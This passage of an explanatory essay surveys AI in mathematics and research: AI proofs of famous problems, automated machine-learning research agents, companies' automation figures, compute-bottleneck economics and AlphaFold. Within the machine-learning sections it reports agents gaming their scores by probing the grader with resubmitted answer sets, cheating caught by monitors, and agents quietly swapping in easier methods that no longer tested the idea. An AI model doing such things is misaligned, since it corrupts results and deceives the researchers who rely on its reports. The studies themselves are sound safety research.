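pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this. It used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

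Nobody could have discovered this by drawing dots, because with δ = 0.014 the new formula overtakes the old one only when log log n exceeds C/0.014. If C were 1, n would need more than 10³⁰ digits.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in the field's top journal if people alone had written it. A later project translated the 18-page proof into Lean, which took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the proof relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library, so the Lean version had to derive it from scratch.

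### Two problems out of 68

A single success doesn't show how often an AI would succeed. To measure that, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems from the 652 still open on his site. He chose 68. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

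OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, and the total computing cost passed $220,000. It solved one problem on all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, while all 172 attempts at problems outside the five failed. Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs on problems of this quality were real but still fairly uncommon.

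The budget had to cover both finding a proof and writing it in Lean, so the score probably understates how many problems the model could have solved with ordinary written proofs. The score was also soon out of date. By October 29, two months after the launch, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### Navier–Stokes

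That release followed a larger claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite.

On September 1, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six still-open Millennium problems. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company "didn't expect it to solve any", as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). After 88 hours, with up to 10,000 agents working at once, the system had a proof that a singularity can form in a solution to the Navier-Stokes equations. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

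The proof covers two of the four official versions of the problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that in both, an outside force drives the fluid, whereas most people who mention the problem mean the versions without one. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes, said that the problem had "apparently been settled". But its rules for awarding the prize, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

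A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge has since compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they don't match, a problem the kernel couldn't detect. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the computer has checked the Lean proof but not the written one, which mathematicians have spent weeks trying to follow.

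There is also a dispute about how much the AI did by itself. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for about a year with the help of AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies that their work influenced the proof. Even a rumour that a problem is close to solved would help a company decide where to use its computing power.

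### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased AI model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Counting each group as one solved problem gives a success rate of about 9%, but some groups contain only partial progress, and OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve.

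The company also said nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised another fourteen. It withdrew the three because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. None of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one by late November. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the other proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

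### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have tried to prove since 1859, states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he had proved it, working with Anthropic's Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several Lean checkers had accepted every step.

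Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Masullo had shared his work months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. Computers checked Alpöge's 17 million lines in about a day.

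### What people still did

People chose most of the problems. Bloom picked the 68 for Epoch AI, and the Millennium problems come from a list that mathematicians drew up in 2000. But asking an AI to work on a famous problem takes little expertise. In August 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis then, but it proved that more than 66% of the special points lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%.

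AI systems can also collect problems. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that collected 1,600 open problems from recent papers on combinatorics and algorithms and attempted them all. People selected 250 of its answers for assessment, and the researchers estimate that it solved 90. For a separate set of conference papers, they report only the four results that they had checked carefully and the papers' authors had confirmed. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a larger search, which scanned 34,890 papers for signs of an open problem and found 42,483. Its results are also candidates for mathematicians to inspect.

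In both projects, researchers had already decided in the original papers that the problems were worth asking. OpenAI's model may have posed some questions itself. Several mathematicians suspect this because, they told Scientific American, some of the questions in the October release were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

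People also had to check that the formal statements were right. AI translated 18 of Epoch AI's problems into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation. For the Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI announced in October, a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem. They were satisfied, though they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

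Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or credits the right people. After OpenAI published ten other results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean also doesn't measure importance. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof.

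Reading is now the slowest step. A mathematician who needed a week for each of the 722 manuscripts would take almost fourteen years to read them all. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a similar experience on a smaller scale. They told groups of AI agents to make progress in several areas of theory, without giving them ideas, and within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months. By Amdahl's law, making the agents faster would do little to speed up research that has to wait for people to read it.

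### Whether mathematicians will be overtaken

In July 2025, the same Lean chat participant thought it "not unlikely" that AI far beyond the best human mathematicians would arrive within a year or two. Gusev and Bernal Neira also expect AI agents to far surpass people in some fields, probably starting with mathematics. The best reason to believe them is that mathematics gives an AI fast and reliable feedback, so its progress doesn't have to wait for physical experiments. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came thirteen months after the announcement that wrongly presented a literature search as a discovery.

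However, a mathematician worked with Claude on that proof, and it is unclear how much he contributed. Some of the other successes used approaches that people had already developed. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, extends Balaban's techniques. The second half of the same Millennium problem, which asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, has no similar starting point. Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", though he adds that he might be wrong.

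In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that proving it will take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude came up with the new idea, it would be hard to argue that AI can only extend what people have started. Mathematicians will have to read Claude's proof to find out whether it did.

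For some mathematicians, reading and understanding the proof matters most. In *Science with ASI*, Hamid imagines an oracle that announces that the Riemann hypothesis is true. He argues that most mathematicians would be disappointed, because they want to know why it is true. He then imagines that the oracle also supplies a clear proof, which people can verify line by line but which is full of unfamiliar constructions. Mathematicians would still have many questions about what the constructions are and how they relate to the rest of mathematics. This second case is close to what happened in November, although the 17 million lines of Lean are hard to read.

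Bloom applies a similar standard when he asks whether an AI proof has taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. For the unit-distance result, his answer was "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected. He expects number theorists to look at other geometry problems as a result. They would not have had that lead if they had learned only that Erdős was wrong.

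Hamid concludes that people will always have a crucial role in understanding what an AI discovers and in asking new questions. He gives no reason why an AI couldn't ask the questions, and judging by the October release, one may already have done so. Some uses of a theorem also don't require anyone to understand it, since another Lean proof can rely on the Riemann hypothesis even if nobody knows why it is true. His argument is stronger when the goal is for people to understand mathematics, because although an AI could write a much better explanation than 17 million lines of code, someone would still have to learn it.

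## Machine-learning research, where experiments are computations

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. During training, the program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that control its behaviour, until it does well on the examples. Much of the research is about finding better ways to train. A researcher might suspect that a language model learns more if it is trained on easy examples before hard ones. To test this, she trains one model that way and another on the same examples in random order, then compares their scores on questions that were not among the examples.

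Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether the change will help, so this is an experiment in the same sense as the yeast test. But it runs entirely on computers, so an AI scientist can do it without a robot arm. Such a test usually takes more time and computing power than checking a proof, since a small model may take half an hour to train and the largest ones take months on many thousands of chips. Still, if laboratory work were the main reason research needed people, machine learning ought to be one of the first fields to stop needing them.

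### The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities built a system called The AI Scientist to go through the whole cycle without human help. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. It works as follows:

1. A person names an area of machine learning. A language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, and searches a database of papers so that it can discard ideas too close to existing work.
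2. The system writes the code. One version modifies a working program that a person supplies, and a later version starts from nothing.
3. It runs the experiments, repairs code that crashes, and keeps notes on the results.
4. It fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and graphs, and searches for papers to cite.
5. An automated reviewer, also a language model, scores the finished paper.

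The later version spends most of its effort on the third step. It keeps a tree of attempts, each new branch a modified copy of an earlier script, and runs several branches at once. The system marks a branch as buggy if its script crashes or if a model that inspects the graphs finds a nonsensical axis. It repairs some of the buggy branches and tries to improve the best of the others. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts one at a time to see which matter. Each run is limited to an hour, and a whole paper takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

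Yamada and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with those of a major conference. On papers too recent to have been in its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers had scored the same in an earlier experiment, in which a different conference sent some papers to two separate committees. But the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the equivalent figure for people was 17%, so relying on it alone to filter papers would let through a lot of weak work.

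The team also had human reviewers assess three generated papers, which it submitted to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and passed the first round of review. The other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned from the start.

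The workshop accepts 70% of submissions. Someone who sent it three papers of average quality could expect about two acceptances, and would get at least one 97% of the time if the decisions were independent. One acceptance out of three is evidence that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it matches the people who usually submit there. The workshop was also looking for interesting negative results, and the accepted paper reported one. The team's researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepts 32% of submissions.

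People also picked the most promising ideas and drafts at each stage, and checked that the code did what the idea required. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. Somebody would still have had to find the three good papers among the others.

### Four attempts with simpler tools

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far language models could get with basic tools and little guidance. They set up six agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions, and gave each one a stage of the work, such as proposing hypotheses or planning experiments. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Starting from more than 135 published papers, Trehan and Chopra narrowed the agents' ideas to four after asking the researchers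 who wrote the original papers for their opinions of the ideas.

Three of the four attempts failed. One was meant to train a model of a simulated world together with a particular method for planning inside it. The agent ran into time limits after only 1% of the training steps. It treated the delay as an error and rewrote the program around a simpler, more familiar method that would run faster but no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift and saw it in all three failures. The agents also kept returning to outdated software, presumably from their own training, even when their instructions told them to look up the current version.

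The fourth attempt led to a paper on detecting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into breaking its rules. It went to Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required every paper to have an AI as its first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers judged the paper a borderline accept. It too reported a negative result, because the detection method it examined didn't work well. Trehan and Chopra credit AI with at least 95% of the experimental design, coding and writing. But people edited the draft with Claude Code, partly to tone down its claims, and people rather than agents decided to stop most of the failing experiments.

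### Two questions from unpublished papers

A published acceptance doesn't show how many other papers the same system wrote that its developers never mentioned. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore used a different test. They found researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, another leading conference, but had not yet made them public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent the main question from each paper, then asked the researchers, who had spent months on that question, to review what the agent wrote.

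One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to cover running the agent itself, and a separate allowance for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a fault in the software connecting the model to its tools, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

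Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses were much like their own early ones. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, took a weak negative result as final, and moved on to something less ambitious. In terms of information gain, their tests were only a little better than a coin toss, but they acted as if the results had removed the full bit of uncertainty. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other agent abandoned six approaches in fourteen hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

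A larger budget probably wouldn't have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also got plenty of criticism from a second copy of the model, which reviewed the drafts about fifteen times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and didn't make a novel contribution either.

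Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon start to improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research, and more capable models have come out since. Still, a shortage of experiments does not easily explain the results, since the agents could have run many more.

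### When people supply the score

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI becomes more capable than people, they will have to train systems whose work they can't reliably correct. As a small-scale version of this, the agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker model, many of which were wrong. Their score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

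PGR = (A − W) / (S − W)

where W is the accuracy of the weak model, S is the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct answers, and A is the accuracy it reaches with the agents' method. If W were 60%, S were 80% and A were 75%, the PGR would be 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem, prepared the data, defined the score and supplied working code for the older methods. They had also given each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly.

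The gain did not carry over well to a realistic setting. When the team tried one of the best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the score improved by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. Some agents had also raised their scores without solving the problem. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set, and infer the correct answer from whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents found.

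In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied automated research to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. One was sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small model out of the behaviour. Training for each proposal lasted about 30 minutes on one chip.

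A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed, then combined the results using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so agents couldn't win by specialising in one test. The top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved the model on a further test that the agents never saw.

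For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in these areas proposed 30 ideas, taking up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, in 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not see how an idea scored and then revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their lead is luck.

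A further experiment comes closer to testing whether the agents needed the researchers. In thirty new runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in another thirty they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Wen and colleagues had found that starting directions helped, but the newer model or the change of problem could account for the difference.

In this study, people still chose the ten behaviours and the models, built and validated the tests, and made the rules, which forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model. They also set up the monitoring that caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had no tests built for them, so they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question,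 and they did this badly.

So these agents can take over the search for a method once somebody has defined success precisely. For some research questions, success is hard to define that way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge, and that automated work on them could look convincing while containing serious errors that both people and AI agents miss. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research.

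### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies have published figures on how much they have automated their own research and development of better AI systems. These figures cover far more work than the experiments above, but they come from internal records that outsiders can't check, and the companies have a commercial interest in the results.

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person in its research organisation worked.

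OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, and an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

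Anthropic announced on September 17 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D. That share was for August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means level AL4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

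Delegating 26% of a company's research to AI would make its research 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law, if that work had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none. The real speed-up could be smaller, since someone has to supervise the AI, or larger, since AI also helps with most of the rest.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. People had to review all that code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing it became the constraint. Mathematicians have the same problem with the hundreds of AI manuscripts they haven't had time to read.

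### Why computing power sets the pace

In machine-learning research, computing power is the bottleneck for experiments, because each run occupies chips that can't be used for other work until it finishes. Reviewing might one day go faster, if people come to trust AI to do it, but the experiments would still have to run.

In the study of the ten bad behaviours, an agent with one chip could complete at most 96 training runs in 48 hours, at 30 minutes per run. If each run took two days, it could complete only one, however many ideas it had. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem, because some failures may appear only when an AI has been working on a task for days. They suggest training a model to forecast which experiments will succeed, so that the slow runs go to the most promising ideas. This would replace some experiments with thought, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It would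 save runs, but the forecasts would have to be accurate, and training the forecaster would itself require experiments.

Researchers can often test an idea on a small model first, which takes much less computation. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as happened in an attempt to use an agent's method on Claude Sonnet 4. So researchers have to run at least some experiments on large models to be confident about them.

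An episode at OpenAI suggests strong demand for chips within the company. On August 7, the company restricted work on its new model, Astra, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to one type of training for models of that class fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models almost at once. OpenAI says this fits with accounts from staff, who found other uses for the chips. A laboratory short of ideas would probably have left more of them idle. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

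### How much extra labour can achieve

Economists have a standard formula for how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of research, K is computing power and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The number a, between 0 and 1, gives the present importance of computing power. If a = 0.5, then 1% more computing power on its own makes research about 0.5% faster.

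The number ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1, the inputs are interchangeable, and enough labour could make up for having no chips. As ρ falls, each input becomes less useful without more of the other.

Suppose that AI makes research labour almost unlimited while the number of chips stays the same, so that K = 1 and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. At ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is 1/L. The labour term then disappears from the formula, leaving

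Y = a^(1/ρ)

This is a ceiling on the pace of research. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. With ρ = −1, it is 0.5^(−1), or only twice today's pace. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a). With a = 0.5 and K = 1, Y is the square root of L, which has no ceiling.

The table gives the pace of research for different amounts of labour, with a = 0.5 and computing power unchanged.

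| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

With ten times the labour, the four rows give fairly similar values. They diverge only when labour has grown far beyond anything a laboratory has experienced, so past data are a poor guide to which row is right. The row for ρ = −1 is Amdahl's law, with computing power as the part of the job that nobody has sped up.

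The ceilings also depend heavily on a. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 when a is 0.5, about 410 when a is 0.3, and about 6 when a is 0.7. The ceilings are also proportional to computing power, so a company that doubled its chips would double its ceiling.

### The dispute over ρ

Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argued in a 2025 essay on compute bottlenecks that ρ is probably close to zero. In that case, computing power would not hold research back much until AI had made research many times faster. He doubted that estimates from the rest of the economy, which tend to give lower values, apply to such extreme changes in labour. He also argued that abundant and very capable researchers would find ways to learn more from small experiments, and that more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments.

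Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were more sceptical. They argued that AI progress depends on computing power and data as well as researchers' thinking, so automating the thinking would speed up progress by much less than the growth in AI labour suggests. Researchers keep finding that results on small models don't settle what will happen on large ones, which supports this view. The agents that beat human ideas using half-hour runs on one chip support Davidson's view, but they were working on small models, where runs already needed little computing power.

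Later in 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. When K was all the computing power a company used for research, labour appeared to be a good substitute for it. When they allowed for the growing size of the best models, the two appeared to be strong complements, meaning neither is much use without the other.

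The two versions differ in what they count as an experiment. If a company's computing power grows a hundredfold, but training the best models also takes a hundred times as much computing power, the company can run a hundred times as many experiments of the old size but no more at full scale. The right value of ρ therefore depends on how often an idea needs a full-scale test, and data on four companies aren't enough to determine that. A laboratory could learn more by giving some of its research teams much less computing power than others and comparing their progress.

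### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The value of ρ matters so much to these writers because AI research, unlike yeast genetics, produces something that can do more of the research. Better AI adds to L, which speeds up the search for still better AI.

With a fixed stock of chips and ρ below zero, this loop cannot accelerate for ever, because each improvement in AI brings research closer to the ceiling, where more labour makes almost no difference. Research could then settle at a pace many times today's. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling, but progress could still slow. At ρ = 0 and a = 0.5, doubling the labour makes research about 41% faster. If each doubling of AI's abilities also took twice as much research as the one before, the doublings would come further and further apart.

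The formula also treats research labour as a single quantity, although the agents tested so far are far better at some parts of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues address this in a 2026 report for the Elasticity Institute on the economics of self-improving AI. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the report separates broad AI capabilities from narrow ones, considers what would follow if only the narrow ones sped up, and calls for more data comparing AI with human researchers across the whole range of their work. If AI multiplied the labour of coding a thousandfold but people still had to decide when to abandon a failing approach, the formula's L would not grow a thousandfold, because laboratories would be short of good judgement as well as chips.

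## AlphaFold, and the measurements it learned from

Some machine-learning experiments finish in half an hour. Measuring a single protein's shape can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). AlphaFold, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, predicts the shape in minutes without any experiment, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. If AI has made laboratory work unnecessary in any field of biology, that field is most likely structural biology.

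### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred small molecules of 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For example, if the yeast biologist's gene codes for an enzyme that helps make lysine, the enzyme probably works because part of it fits a particular molecule.

Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from the gene's DNA, but the protein's shape is much harder to find. Physicists understand the forces between atoms, so in principle a computer could calculate how the chain will fold. But Hill and Stein cite an estimate that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all at 10¹³ per second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

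Biologists most often measure a protein's shape by X-ray crystallography. They get cells to produce the protein, purify it, grow it into crystals and fire X-rays at them. The crystals scatter the X-rays into a pattern, from which the researchers work out the positions of the atoms. Many attempts fail. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes a large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 and published structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it had selected.

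### How AlphaFold makes a prediction

AlphaFold relies on clues left by evolution. Given a protein's sequence, it searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up. Suppose the 20th amino acid has a positive charge in most species and the 85th has a negative one, but in a few species both charges are reversed. The two are far apart on the chain but probably touch in the folded protein, because if only one charge had changed, they would have repelled each other and the protein might have stopped working.

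Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain how the program uses such clues. Its neural network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. It uses each table to update the other over 48 rounds of calculation. It also processes positions in threes, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A and C can't be far apart. Another part of the network then converts the tables into coordinates, starting with every amino acid at the same point and moving and rotating each one into place. The network runs the whole process four times, feeding each result into the next run, and gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

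The related sequences suggest which parts of the chain are close together. To turn those hints into exact positions, the network had to train on proteins whose shapes people had already measured. AlphaFold can also use the structure of a similar protein as a template, but it does nearly as well without one.

AlphaFold depends much more on the related sequences. Its accuracy drops sharply with fewer than about 30 of them, but going above about 100 makes little difference. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases, which include sequences from organisms in soil and seawater, the average score on a standard test fell by 6.1 points out of 100.

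DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on its own predictions. An early version predicted the structures of about 350,000 sequences, and the most confident predictions made up three quarters of the examples in the final training. This improved the results considerably, but the early version had learned from measured structures, so its predictions depended on them too.

### Forty-seven years of measurements

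The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. *Protein Data Bank*, a review of its holdings, says the archive began in 1971 with seven structures. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish papers about them. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that at least 60,000 structural biologists have contributed.

AlphaFold's training set included structures released up to April 30, 2018, so it drew on 47 years of work. Scientific American gives about 150,000 structures available in 2018, while Mohnen and Gans give about 170,000 for the training set. The archive often holds several structures of the same protein, and Jumper and colleagues put the number of different proteins at around 100,000.

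Replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $13 billion, or $100,000 for each of 130,000 structures, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, an earlier paper about the archive. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion for an archive of nearly 90,000 structures, at about $70,000 each.

Training AlphaFold was very cheap by comparison. The blogger couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, estimates that the computing would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, less than many laboratories spend on a single structure. This excludes salaries and failed designs, but even a thousand training runs would cost less than 1% of the $13 billion.

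In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted structures for 365,000 proteins, including almost all human ones. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reports that, until then, structures determined by experiment had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. A year later the collection had grown to more than 200 million predictions, nearly one for every protein sequence then known.

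### A test against unpublished structures

Biologists trusted these predictions partly because AlphaFold had passed a blind test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) have collected structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so a program can't do well by memorising them. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predictions, which the organisers compare with the measurements.

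The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. If a prediction puts 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2 and all of them within 4, it scores (60 + 80 + 100 + 100)/4, or 85. CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result.

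Until 2016, the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40. The first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, the version described above, reached nearly 90 in 2020. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that had no close match in the training data, and the typical error was only 1.46 ångströms.

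CASP can continue only while laboratories keep measuring new structures. It also needs money, and Greener (2025) writes that it struggled for funding until Google gave it a reprieve.

### What the predictions leave out

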